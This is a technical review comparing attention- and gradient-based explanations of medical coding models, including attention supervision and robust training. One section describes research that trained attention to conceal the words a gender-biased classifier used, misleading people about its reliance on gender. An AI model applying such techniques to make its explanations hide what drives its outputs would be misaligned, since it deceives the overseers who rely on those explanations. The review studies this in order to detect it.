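Attention more often leaves out part of the evidence, while gradients more often highlight words that don't matter, so a coder's choice between them depends on which error is worse. *Order in the Court* cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why the faithfulness of attention matters when gradient-based and similar methods exist. In this model, at least, using gradients alone would lose some of what attention provides.

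### Unstable attention and punctuation

Attention explanations also depend heavily on the seed. The standard deviation of token F1 is 5.3 percentage points for attention and 1.2 for input times gradient. For comprehensiveness, the standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.01. The ten models are almost equally accurate, so a hospital that retrained its model on the same records could get noticeably better or worse explanations while seeing almost no change in accuracy.

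Edin and colleagues traced much of this variation to what they call special tokens, which contain no letters or digits, such as brackets, asterisks and line breaks. These make up 32.2% of all tokens in the test records but only 5.8% of the tokens that coders marked as evidence.

Across the ten models, attention explanations scored worse on both token F1 and comprehensiveness when special tokens made up a larger share of the five highest-scored tokens. The same was true of AttInGrad, although it gave special tokens somewhat less weight. For input times gradient, this share was moderately related to token F1 and unrelated to comprehensiveness.

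The correlation with token F1 is partly automatic, because coders rarely mark punctuation, so a highlighted bracket nearly always counts as an error. The correlation with comprehensiveness is more informative. When attention falls on brackets, masking the top-ranked tokens lowers the output less. One would expect this if the bracket's position only held information from a nearby word, because the word is still in the text when the bracket is masked, and the encoder can store its information at the masked position or elsewhere.

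At least some of the brackets that receive attention probably influence the output. Another possible explanation is that they receive spare attention without affecting the output much. The weights must sum to 1 even when a record contains little evidence for a code, so the attention has to go somewhere, and positions with small value vectors would hardly affect the output. But the gradient would be small at such positions, so multiplying attention by its gradient should improve the explanations. Doing so gave a token F1 of 34.8%, slightly below that of raw attention.

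To see how much of the problem special tokens explain, Edin and colleagues set their scores to zero and measured token F1 again:

| Method | Average before, % | Average after, % | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 42.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Attention | 36.5 | 40.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| Input times gradient | 31.6 | 31.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

This filter gives attention most of the improvement that AttInGrad provides, and it takes almost no effort to apply. It also makes both methods more stable. But attention is still 2.2 points behind AttInGrad, and Edin and colleagues take this as a sign that AttInGrad does more than filter out punctuation.

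Two kinds of error could explain the rest. The encoder may store information at ordinary words such as "patient" or "the", which the filter doesn't remove. The filter also can't restore attention that a word has lost, so "hypertension" may still rank below "patient" after the bracket is removed. Attention's remaining standard deviation of 3.9 points, three times that of input × gradient, suggests that such errors are common.

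The filtering test measured only plausibility. Removing brackets from the highlights was bound to improve agreement with coders who seldom mark brackets, but it may or may not improve comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A more direct test of the storage hypothesis would replace the encoded vector at the bracket's position with one from a record without hypertension. If the output for I10 then fell sharply, that would show that the information was stored at the bracket's position.

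### Attention in CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD

Li and colleagues tested the attention of three older coding models, of which only PLM-ICD has a pre-trained transformer as its encoder. They used MIMIC-III with ICD-9 codes and MIMIC-IV with ICD-10 codes, testing both the full code sets and the 50 most common codes. For each record, they removed the most-attended tokens, or kept only those, and measured how much the model's precision fell. Precision was the share of correct codes among the eight most probable, or the five most probable when there were only 50 codes.

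PLM-ICD did best when only 200 tokens, chosen by attention, remained from each record, which is 11% to 16% of a record. Its precision fell by about 10% with the 50 common codes and by about 25% with the full sets. LAAT was similar overall, and CAML was worse than both on three of the four datasets. The chosen tokens therefore preserve most of the models' accuracy.

The models ranked differently when the most-attended tokens were removed. LAAT's precision generally fell the most, while PLM-ICD's fell the least on the two MIMIC-III datasets. By the usual interpretation, PLM-ICD would have the least faithful attention of the three on those datasets, despite its good sufficiency results.

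Another possible cause is pre-training. PLM-ICD's encoder learned from large amounts of text by predicting hidden words from the words around them. If "hypertension" is removed but "takes lisinopril" remains, the encoder may infer the diagnosis from the drug. LAAT and CAML had less opportunity to learn such connections. The best possible comprehensiveness score differs between models, so a perfect explanation of PLM-ICD could score lower than a perfect explanation of LAAT.

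The result for PLM-CA shows that this recovery has limits. PLM-CA uses the same pre-trained encoder as PLM-ICD, yet masking its most-attended tokens lowered the output for the explained code by 82% on average. The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues used a less sensitive measure. A code can lose most of its probability and stay in the top eight if the other codes also lose theirs.

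The measure also compares predictions with the correct codes, whereas faithfulness concerns whatever the model predicted, right or wrong. If removing a misleading word eliminated a wrong prediction, precision could rise even though the explanation had correctly identified the word responsible. Comparing attention with gradients and with a random ranking on each of the three models would be more informative than comparing the models with one another.

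### A check on images

Image classifiers can be used to test whether the ranking of explanation methods holds outside text. In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) trained two copies of a vision transformer on photographs of 200 bird species, one to classify the photographs and the other to help write captions for them. They then trained both copies to classify, using the same settings, and the final accuracies were similar, at 85.7% and 84.7%.

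They explained the predictions with attention rollout and with a gradient-weighted version of it. The gradient-weighted version gives more weight to attention heads whose attention has a larger gradient for the predicted class, rather than averaging all heads equally.

The test hides more and more of the image and averages the probability of the correct species over all steps. A low average is better if the most important regions are hidden first, and a high average is better if they are hidden last.

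| Encoder and first-stage training | Most important first: rollout | Most important first: gradient-weighted | Least important first: rollout | Least important first: gradient-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, classification | 0.120 | 0.176 | 0.782 | 0.772 |
| Base, captions | 0.090 | 0.133 | 0.714 | 0.705 |
| Large, classification | 0.181 | 0.143 | 0.751 | 0.769 |
| Large, captions | 0.157 | 0.127 | 0.698 | 0.712 |

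Plain rollout does better than the gradient-weighted version on both tests with the base encoder but worse on both with the large encoder, regardless of the type of training. So rollout, by far the weakest real method in medical coding, can be the better choice in another model, and the choice may depend on encoder size alone. However, the large-encoder results appear to come from a single training run, and the medical coding results show that attention can vary a lot between runs.

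Caption training lowered the averages in every column. The probability dropped faster when important regions were removed, which Kibria and Lafond interpret as consistent with more faithful explanations. But it also dropped faster when unimportant regions were removed, which counts against the explanations. A model that loses confidence more easily whatever is hidden would produce both results, and hiding random regions would test for this.

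## Results when attention is supervised

Training attention on marked evidence made the medical coding model's attention weights agree more closely with human coders, but there is no sign that it made them more faithful. Edin and colleagues trained ten models with attention supervision and compared them with the ten standard ones. The table gives averages and standard deviations over seeds, with the standard model first in each pair of columns.

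| Attribution method | Token F1, %, standard | Token F1, %, supervised | Comprehensiveness, standard | Comprehensiveness, supervised | Sufficiency, standard | Sufficiency, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 42.2 ± 3.7 | 0.82 ± 0.08 | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.42 ± 0.15 |
| Attention times its gradient | 34.8 ± 5.0 | 37.4 ± 4.1 | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.77 ± 0.06 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.41 ± 0.14 |
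| Input times gradient | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 32.0 ± 1.4 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 32.2 ± 1.7 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.28 ± 0.10 |
| DeepLIFT | 31.2 ± 1.5 | 31.3 ± 1.2 | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.76 ± 0.01 | 0.18 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.09 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 43.0 ± 1.9 | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.05 | 0.34 ± 0.12 |
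| Attention rollout | 3.1 ± 0.2 | 2.9 ± 0.1 | 0.39 ± 0.02 | 0.39 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 0.47 ± 0.08 |
| Random | 0.4 ± 0.1 | 0.4 ± 0.0 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.08 | 0.93 ± 0.08 |

Attention's token F1 rose by 5.6 points, its span recall rose from 53.2% to 60.5%, and the share of empty explanations fell from 21.1% to 13.5%. Token F1 rose just as much for codes that the models predicted correctly (39.6% to 45.2%), so the gain doesn't come from the missed codes.

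Setting the scores of special tokens such as brackets to zero, a much simpler step, raised the standard model's attention F1 by 3.7 points, about two-thirds of the gain from supervision. Supervised training may therefore mainly reduce the model's attention to punctuation, but Edin and colleagues analyzed special tokens only for the standard model.

The faithfulness scores are less encouraging. Attention's comprehensiveness rose by 0.02, well within the variation between seeds. Its sufficiency got worse by 0.13, about two and a half times the standard error of the difference, so seed variation is unlikely to explain the change.

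Comparing methods within each model avoids most of the problems of comparing scores between models, and it also shows no improvement. Apart from ties, the attribution methods rank in the same order as in the standard model on both measures. On sufficiency, attention is 0.12 behind input times gradient in the standard model and 0.16 behind in the supervised one, although one would expect the gap to close if supervision had made attention more faithful.

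### Why sufficiency got worse for most methods

Sufficiency also got worse for input times gradient (0.17 to 0.26), Integrated Gradients (0.19 to 0.28), DeepLIFT (0.18 to 0.26) and AttInGrad (0.22 to 0.34). These methods use different formulas, and three of them don't use the attention weights as scores, so the most likely cause of the shared decline is a change in the model they explain.

The sufficiency test masks about 95% of an average record, and the supervised model may perform worse under such heavy masking than the standard model does. The random ranking can't be used to check this, because its sufficiency was already 0.92 in the standard model and can't go above 1.

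Rollout's sufficiency stayed at 0.47, which does not fit this explanation well. If rollout finds the right 128-token segment but loses the order of the words within it, its sufficiency test leaves many words from one passage, while the tests of the other methods leave isolated words from all over the record. Rollout's score may have stayed the same because the supervised model has trouble only with isolated words. However, all four rollout figures, including the standard deviations, are identical for the two models, so a copying error is also possible.

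A plausible reason why supervision would make isolated words less useful is that the attention loss rewards weight on the position of "hypertension", wherever the information at that position comes from. The encoder can satisfy the loss by moving information from neighboring words to that position. "Hypertension" then receives the attention, but part of the content comes from its neighbors, so the output falls if either the word or its neighbors are missing.

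This would leave comprehensiveness unchanged and make sufficiency worse, as observed. It is also consistent with the rise in the sum of the two scores, from 0.92 to 1.02 for input times gradient and from 1.11 to 1.26 for attention. The sum would be 1 if every word contributed separately, and it would rise if the model came to need more words in combination.

The change seems to vary a lot between training runs. The standard deviation of sufficiency doubled for attention and tripled for input times gradient. For input times gradient, five runs at 0.17 and five at 0.35 would give about the right average and spread, as would a change of varying size in all ten. One or two bad runs could not produce these figures if the rest had stayed at 0.17.

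Two simple tests could separate the model from the explanations:

- Keep only the evidence that coders marked, mask everything else, and compare how far each model's output falls. No attribution method is involved, so a larger fall in the supervised model would have to come from the model.
- Swap the rankings, so that the supervised model gets the words that the standard model's gradients ranked highest, and the reverse. If the supervised model does worse with both rankings, its own rankings are not the main problem.

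### Did supervision repair only the explanation?

One reason Edin and colleagues suspect that supervision mainly repaired attention, and not the model's logic, is that the gradient-based explanations barely became more plausible. The token F1 of input times gradient rose by 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.6, so the true gain could be one point but not as large as attention's. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gained 0.3 and 0.1 points. DeepLIFT's span recall rose from 45.1% to 48.9%, but its precision fell by two points, which suggests that recall rose because more tokens passed the threshold. Its recall at 5, which needs no threshold, rose only from 36.1% to 36.7%.

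Edin and colleagues also point out that AttInGrad beat plain attention by 4.9 points of F1 in the standard model but by only 0.8 in the supervised one. Supervision and multiplication by the gradient may therefore fix some of the same errors. But in the supervised model, 13.5% of attention explanations are still empty, compared with 1.2% for AttInGrad, and AttInGrad still has better sufficiency.

The claim about plausibility holds up fairly well, but the stronger claim that supervision left the model's reasoning unchanged does not. The sufficiency of input times gradient changed from 0.17 to 0.26. If the two models computed the same function, they would have the same input gradients and the same outputs on any given masked record, so sufficiency could not have changed. Supervision therefore changed something about how the model combines words, even though the model predicts codes about as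 accurately as before and its gradients agree with coders about as often.

Gradient F1 is also fairly insensitive to improvements in reasoning. Coders often marked only one of several mentions of a diagnosis, and gradients tend to underrate repeated evidence. A model could start to rely on "hypertension" instead of "lisinopril" in some records without changing the average F1 much. Masking drug names and diagnosis names separately in both models would show such a shift more directly.

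### The small number of marked records

Only 181 of the 47,900 training records had marked evidence, which may be too few to change how the model assigns codes. They could still change its attention in general, because all codes share the key table that helps determine the attention weights. A general adjustment, such as giving brackets less weight, can therefore carry over to codes with no marked evidence, but learning which words justify a rare procedure cannot.

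This suggests comparing the gain in attention F1 for codes that have marked evidence in the 181 records with the gain for codes that have none. Similar gains would suggest that the model had learned in general to ignore punctuation and other uninformative positions. A gain only for the marked codes would mean that it had learned specific evidence, or perhaps the coders' habits. This second outcome is a real possibility, because Beckh and colleagues found that the supervised model's lead over a gradient-regularized one nearly disappeared once they accepted equivalent words.

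The small number of marked records may also explain why the runs differ so much. On these records, the attention loss could be far larger than the coding loss, which averages over thousands of codes that are mostly absent and easy to reject. A few large updates could then push the runs in different directions. Edin and colleagues took the weight of the attention loss from experiments on another architecture, so a smaller weight might avoid the damage to sufficiency.

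The test set is small too. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that its 61 records gave many of their experiments low statistical power, although each record has about 14 codes. The standard deviations between seeds don't measure this uncertainty, because all the models were tested on the same records.

### Evidence marked by a language model

Few records have their evidence marked, so Li and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2-Flash, do the marking. They released its markings for 122,000 MIMIC-IV records. They used such markings to train the attention of PLM-ICD on the 50 most common codes, adding an attention loss to the usual coding loss.

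Accuracy stayed about the same, with micro F1 falling from 73.4% to 73.3% and macro F1 from 68.2% to 67.9%. Agreement with human evidence improved by about one point on each of four measures. For example, token F1 rose from 9.5% to 10.6% when the 50 most-attended tokens served as the explanation.

Highlighting 50 tokens per code keeps F1 low for any model, but this explains only part of the result. The human annotators marked roughly 13 tokens per code, so 50 highlighted tokens that included all of theirs would have an F1 of a little over 40%. The gain may also be due to chance, since the main results don't report the spread between seeds and the attention F1 of Edin and colleagues' standard models had a standard deviation of more than five points.

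Li and colleagues report faithfulness in their main text only for models with standard training, so it is unclear whether their supervised model's sufficiency also got worse.

Their loss treats every token as a separate yes-or-no decision:

loss for one code = −Σ_j [ M_j · ln a_j + (1 − M_j) · ln(1 − a_j) ]

Here a_j is the attention weight of token j, and M_j is 1 if Gemini marked the token and 0 otherwise. The formula sums over all codes, including those the record doesn't have. For those codes, every M_j is 0, and the loss is lowest when attention is spread evenly over the whole record. The loss is 1.39 when attention is split between two tokens and about 1.00 when it is spread over 1,700.

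If the training follows this formula, it could make attention less useful for checking wrong suggestions. If the model wrongly suggests a hypertension code for the heart-failure patient on lisinopril, a faithful explanation would concentrate on the drug. But the loss penalizes concentrated attention for any code without evidence, so the coder might see only scattered highlights.

Li and colleagues also tried a model that labels stretches of text with codes, as other systems label names of people and places. A record gets a code if any stretch of its text gets that label. The labeled text agreed with human evidence much better than PLM-ICD's attention did, with a token F1 of 21.8% against 8.1%, but macro F1 for the codes fell from 61.1% to 53.5%. The labeled text is more tightly connected to the code than an attention weight is, because the model can't assign the code without labeling some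 text. It still doesn't show which words made the model apply the label. For example, the model could label "hypertension" only because "lisinopril" is next to it.

### Training attention without marked evidence

Liu (2026), in *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback*, replaces marked evidence with feedback from deleting words. The method, AttCal, works as follows:

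1. Sample a few tokens to delete, choosing tokens with more attention more often.
2. Measure how far the deletion moves the text's representation in a small network trained on the classification task.
3. Adjust the attention layers so that tokens whose deletion causes a large shift receive more attention.

This is closer to training for faithfulness than copying human markings is. But the reward also includes a penalty when a deletion makes the correct label less likely. This penalty, meant to keep training stable, is largest for removing the words a correct prediction depends on most. AttCal therefore favors words that matter, but not in proportion to how much the prediction needs them.

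Liu evaluates the plausibility of the attention, not its faithfulness, by comparing it with words that three annotators chose in 100 movie-review sentences. The overlap between the top three tokens and the annotators' choices was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Language inference and images

An older study suggests that more marked evidence can improve the model itself. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2022) trained a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They turned people's explanations for hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs into targets for attention. Accuracy improved on the original dataset and on other inference datasets, and attention moved away from punctuation and stop words.

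The better accuracy on other datasets suggests that the model learned more useful features there. Attention supervision apparently didn't achieve this in medical coding. But a more accurate model doesn't necessarily have more faithful attention.

The most direct claim of better faithfulness comes from image classification. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, trained classifiers with outlines of the object in each picture. What they call attention is a Grad-CAM heat map, which combines a network's internal feature maps using gradients, so it is closer to a gradient-based explanation than to attention weights. Their training adds this term to the usual loss:

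average heat outside the object − average heat inside the object

The experiments tested six architectures on breast ultrasound scans and on images of pets and flowers. Heat maps overlapped much more with the objects than under ordinary training. For one network on the pet photographs, the overlap rose from 10.8% to 67.2%. When pixels were removed from hottest to coldest, the area under the curve of the model's confidence in its prediction was 13.6% lower than with ordinary training (lower is better). When pixels were added to a black image in the same order, the area was 6.4% higher (higher is better).

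The abstract of *CAMAL* reports a larger gain of over 35%, but this is relative to training guided by CLIP, a general-purpose model that often pointed to the wrong parts of the picture. Combining the two sets of results suggests, roughly, that the CLIP-guided models had about 40% more area under the removal curve and about 20% less under the insertion curve than models trained without attention supervision, which means they did worse on both measures. Poor targets can apparently do harm, so evidence marked by a language model should be used with caution, because its mistakes could have a similar effect.

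The gains over ordinary training could come from better explanations, changes in the models, or both. Heat maps from the ordinary models often missed the object almost entirely, with overlaps as low as 2%, so the explanations could have improved a lot without any change in the models' reasoning. The supervised models might also lose more confidence when the object is removed, whichever explanation is used. Hundal and colleagues could check this by removing pixels from the images in the same order for both models, starting with the outlined object. If the supervised models lost more confidence, part of the gain would come from the models.

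### Supervising gradients instead of attention

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes supervision of Integrated Gradients scores. An attribution prior is a set of target scores, one per word, which the model's own scores should match. The training loss is:

classification loss + β · (squared distance between target scores and the model's Integrated Gradients scores)

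Some of the targets came from a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The method hid random words from the model and estimated how much each word raised the probability of the correct class. In one version, the prompt also listed all possible classes, to bring out the words that distinguish similar classes. Other targets were the Integrated Gradients scores of an earlier copy of the classifier being trained. The full method combined all of these targets.

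The results for RoBERTa on Banking77, a dataset of questions to a bank, were as follows, in percent:

| Target scores | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 56.7 | 35.9 |
| The earlier copy's Integrated Gradients | 93.0 | 61.8 | 32.8 |
| Combined | 93.5 | 68.2 | 24.0 |

Both faithfulness scores improved, unlike in medical coding. Supervising gradients can be expected to help more than supervising attention, because a network can change its attention weights while still computing the same function. Integrated Gradients scores change only if the function does, so a loss on them has to act on how the output depends on the words.

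The middle row is the most informative because its model was trained to match the classifier's own earlier scores, which contain no new information about which words are good evidence. This training still produced more than 40% of the gain in comprehensiveness and about a quarter of the gain in sufficiency. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a smoother function that gradients describe better, rather than from learning to use better words. Comparisons between models also need the usual caution, especially here, because questions to a bank are short and the best possible scores differ most between models on short texts.

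### Training attention to hide words

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) used attention training for the opposite purpose. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, they chose words that a classifier needed, such as "he" and "she" for identifying a person's gender from a short biography, and penalized attention to them:

penalty = −λ · ln(1 − total attention on the chosen words)

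The penalty is 0.69λ when half the attention is on these words and 0.01λ when 1% is. The trained models gave the words very little attention and lost little accuracy, although deleting the words from the text lowered accuracy. In a study with human participants, the altered attention led people to believe that a gender-biased model did not rely on gender.

This is strong evidence that a loss on attention weights can change the explanation without making the model stop using a word. Training on marked evidence also uses such a loss. If a model relies on "lisinopril" and the coder marked "hypertension", attending to "hypertension" lowers the loss even if the prediction still depends on "lisinopril".

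In the medical coding results, masking the most-attended words lowered the output by 84% on average. Masking them would have barely affected the output if the supervised attention mostly hid what the model was using, so that can't be what usually happens. Pruthi and colleagues also chose words that would create a conflict between accuracy and attention, whereas the words a coder marks as evidence will often be ones the model uses anyway.

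Even with an average of 84%, there could be a minority of codes for which attention doesn't reflect what the model uses. Wrong suggestions, such as hypertension for a patient who takes lisinopril only for heart failure, would be the cases to check. The test would compare where each model's attention ranks the drug name in cases where masking it removes the suggestion from both the standard and the supervised model. A consistently lower rank in the supervised model would mean that the training had hidden the cause of the error from the coder.

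## Results under robust training

Two of the three forms of robust training slightly improved the medical coding model's gradient-based explanations. None changed how attention and gradients ranked against each other on either faithfulness measure. Edin and colleagues had hoped for a larger improvement because a model unaffected by small or irrelevant changes in its input should depend less on irrelevant words, leaving every attribution method fewer of them to highlight.

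### Evidence from images

The hope that robust training would improve explanations came from image classification. A saliency map shows the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, and for an ordinary network it looks mostly like noise. Edin and colleagues cite Ross and Doshi-Velez, who found in 2018 that penalizing input gradients made these maps more plausible as explanations. In the same year, Tsipras and colleagues noticed that adversarial training had a similar effect, making the shapes in the picture visible in the saliency map.

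Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain this with a linear classifier. Its score for an image x is x · z, where z holds one weight per pixel, and the sign of the score decides the class. The distance from x to the nearest image of the other class is:

distance = |x · z| / ‖z‖

The gradient of the score is z, so the formula also measures how well the image and its gradient line up, which Etmann and colleagues call alignment. For a given image, the formula's value is largest when the gradient is a multiple of the image, and the saliency map then looks like the image.

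Take an image with only two pixels, whose values are 3 and 4, and two possible sets of weights:

| Weights | Score | Distance and alignment | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 25 | 25 / 5 = 5 | 9 and 16 |
| −3 and 4 | 7 | 7 / 5 = 1.4 | −9 and 16 |

The first model is much more robust than the second, and its gradient matches the image, but input times gradient is exact for both. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the first model's score by 9 and raises the second model's by 9, as the attributions predict. In a linear model, then, robustness makes the saliency map look better without making the explanation more faithful.

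Robust training may not even make gradient explanations look better for text. People can recognize a dog in a saliency map, but not "hypertension" in a gradient that resembles the word's embedding. Edin and colleagues suspect that differences between text and images made robust training less effective for their model. Etmann and colleagues themselves warn against equating alignment with interpretability.

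They also trained nonlinear image classifiers with gradient penalties of many strengths and attacked each one to measure its robustness. Alignment rose with robustness on ImageNet photographs, while on handwritten digits it rose and then leveled off. Nobody has made these measurements for the medical coding models, so it isn't even clear that they became more robust.

### Curvature

Robust training could make gradients more faithful by making the model less curved. Suppose a model's output is h² + 1.5d, where h is 1 if the record contains "hypertension" and 0 otherwise, and d is defined the same way for "lisinopril". With both words present, input times gradient gives "hypertension" a score of 2 and "lisinopril" a score of 1.5. But removing "hypertension" lowers the output by only 1, and removing "lisinopril" lowers it by 1.5, so the scores rank the two words in the wrong order.

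Now replace h² with h. The output is the same for every combination of present and absent words, but the scores become 1 and 1.5, which are exactly right. For a single input x that drops to zero, the error of input times gradient is:

error = ½ · x² · f″

Here f″ is the curvature at some point between zero and x. Training that lowers the curvature would therefore improve the explanation even if the model still relied on the same words.

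There is reason to doubt that the medical coding models benefited much from this. The PGD noise moved each embedding by at most about 0.0003, whereas replacing a word with a mask token moves it much further. A model that is nearly linear over the smaller distance can still be strongly nonlinear over the larger one.

Flattening the model around the original text can also make the problem worse. If the probability of I10 is 0.94 for the full record and almost zero without its evidence, a model that is flatter near the full record must be steeper somewhere between the two. Gradients at the full record could then miss words that matter a great deal, as they do wherever the output has stopped rising.

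Comparing input times gradient with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, could show whether robust training changes the model's curvature. The two methods give identical scores in a linear model when they use the same baseline. If robust training made the model more linear, their rankings of the words in each record should agree more closely than under standard training.

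### Faithfulness in medical coding

The table gives the sufficiency of each attribution method (lower is better), with standard deviations over ten seeds.

| Attribution method | Standard | Gradient penalty | Token masking | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.23 ± 0.07 | 0.24 ± 0.06 | 0.28 ± 0.08 |
| Attention times its gradient | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.23 ± 0.07 | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 0.28 ± 0.07 |
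| Input times gradient | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 0.14 ± 0.03 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.17 ± 0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.14 ± 0.03 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.18 ± 0.03 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.18 ± 0.03 | 0.14 ± 0.03 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.17 ± 0.03 |
| AttInGrad | 0.22 ± 0.05 | 0.17 ± 0.05 | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.21 ± 0.05 |
| Attention rollout | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 0.41 ± 0.03 | 0.40 ± 0.04 | 0.41 ± 0.04 |
| Random | 0.92 ± 0.08 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.93 ± 0.06 |

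The gradient penalty and token masking improved sufficiency for every real method, while PGD barely changed it for any of them except rollout. With ten runs per training method, the improvements are about two to three times their standard errors under the gradient penalty and about one and a half to two and a half times under token masking. Chance is unlikely to explain all of them, but the results for the seven methods aren't independent, because the methods explain the same ten models.

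Comprehensiveness changed by at most 0.03, except for attention times its gradient, where it rose from 0.77 to 0.82 with the gradient penalty and to 0.81 with PGD. For input times gradient, it rose from 0.75 to 0.77 with both. This difference is small but fairly reliable, since the standard deviations are only 0.01. Higher comprehensiveness does not necessarily mean better explanations, because a model that relies on fewer words can score higher with equally good ones.

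Comparisons within each model avoid this problem. In all three robust models, gradients still have better sufficiency than attention, and attention still has better comprehensiveness. A hospital that preferred one of the two explanations under standard training would therefore have no reason to switch. The sufficiency gap shrank from 0.12 under standard training to 0.09 with the gradient penalty and with token masking, and to 0.11 with PGD.

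Rollout's sufficiency improved by 0.06 or 0.07 under all three robust methods, but its comprehensiveness and its overlap with marked evidence stayed about the same. Rollout probably didn't get better at finding important words. Instead, the robust models themselves may be less affected when most of the record is missing. This interpretation depends on the standard model's sufficiency score of 0.47, which may be a copying error because rollout's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores are exactly the same for the standard and attention-supervised models.

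### Agreement with marked evidence

Edin and colleagues also retrained the standard and robust models without the records that had marked evidence. This let them test agreement with human coders on 242 records instead of 61. The table gives token F1 in percent for both test sets.

| Training | Input times gradient, 61 | Input times gradient, 242 | Attention, 61 | Attention, 242 | AttInGrad, 61 | AttInGrad, 242 |
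|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 32.0 ± 0.8 | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 36.4 ± 2.7 | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 41.5 ± 1.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 33.0 ± 0.7 | 33.2 ± 0.7 | 37.7 ± 5.9 | 38.5 ± 1.1 | 41.2 ± 4.0 | 42.2 ± 0.5 |
| Token masking | 33.1 ± 1.4 | 33.1 ± 0.9 | 37.0 ± 5.5 | 36.8 ± 3.0 | 41.9 ± 3.4 | 42.2 ± 1.7 |
| PGD | 31.4 ± 1.4 | 31.3 ± 1.0 | 35.4 ± 8.3 | 37.7 ± 1.1 | 39.3 ± 7.1 | 41.7 ± 0.8 |

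The gradient penalty and token masking each raised the F1 of input times gradient by a little over one point on both test sets. The larger set includes the smaller one, but the models are new, so the repeated gain is probably real. It is small compared with the 5.6 points that attention supervision added to the F1 of attention.

Token masking's gain comes almost entirely from codes that the model predicted correctly, for which the F1 of input times gradient rose from 33.4% to 35.4%. For missed codes, F1 rose by only 0.2 points. The gradient penalty raised F1 by about one point for both groups.

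The attention results are harder to interpret because a single bad run can dominate them. On the smaller test set, PGD appears to make attention worse and much less stable. But one run scoring 26 points below nine identical runs would be enough to produce the standard deviation of 8.3. The other nine would then average 38.0%, close to the 37.7% on the larger test set. The same calculation for AttInGrad gives 41.5%, compared with 41.7% on the larger set.

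Edin and colleagues similarly suggest that the gradient penalty had better attention results on the larger set because none of its ten runs happened to be an outlier. The standard deviations of 1.1 don't show that robust training stabilizes attention, because the same training methods had standard deviations of 5.9 and 8.3 on the smaller set. Reporting medians, or all ten values, would make such comparisons much more reliable.

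Token masking allows a better comparison because each masked model started as a finished standard model. The standard deviation of attention's F1 is nearly the same before masking (5.3) and after (5.5), which suggests that the ten masked models came from ten different standard models and inherited the quality of their attention. Comparing each masked model with its own starting model would remove most of the variation between seeds.

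Edin and colleagues' main claim is that a robust model with AttInGrad can match the attention explanations of a supervised model without training on marked evidence. AttInGrad on the masked model has an F1 of 41.9% and a sufficiency of 0.18, compared with 42.2% and 0.42 for attention on the supervised model. The claim holds, but robust training contributed little, since AttInGrad already reaches 41.5% and 0.22 on the standard model.

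### Do the robust models use fewer words?

Edin and colleagues tested whether robust training worked because it made the model use fewer words. They measured the entropy of the attribution scores, which is lower when a few words have most of the total score.

| Attribution method | Standard | Gradient penalty | Token masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.00 | 0.73 ± 0.00 |
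| Attention | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.02 |
| AttInGrad | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 0.28 ± 0.02 |

The researchers left PGD out of this test. Entropy hardly changed, but they call the result inconclusive because other changes in the scores could have hidden a reduction in the number of words.

Entropy is also a poor way to count important words in a long record. If entropy is scaled so that 1 means perfectly even scores, a value of 0.74 for a 2,000-token record is what an even spread over about 280 tokens would give. Coders typically mark only a few tokens per code, so the entropy of input times gradient must depend largely on hundreds of small scores. It could stay at 0.74 even if the model had stopped using several irrelevant words.

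A more direct test would be to search for the smallest set of words that keeps the model's output for a code at, say, 90% of its original value. One could start with the full record and repeatedly mask whichever passage lowers the output least, then do the same with single words in the passages that remain. The search doesn't depend on any attribution method. A smaller set in the robust models would support Edin and colleagues' hypothesis.

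### Training on masks and testing with masks

Token masking has an advantage in the sufficiency test because training and the test both replace most of the input with masks. A model could get a better score just from having been trained on such inputs, even if its explanations ranked the words no better.

The results don't show a large effect of this kind. The gradient penalty uses no masks, yet it improved sufficiency slightly more than token masking did. A model that had become insensitive to masks should also lose less of its output in the comprehensiveness test, but the score for input times gradient was 0.76, compared with 0.75 for the standard model. Still, the gradient penalty and token masking may have improved sufficiency for different reasons.

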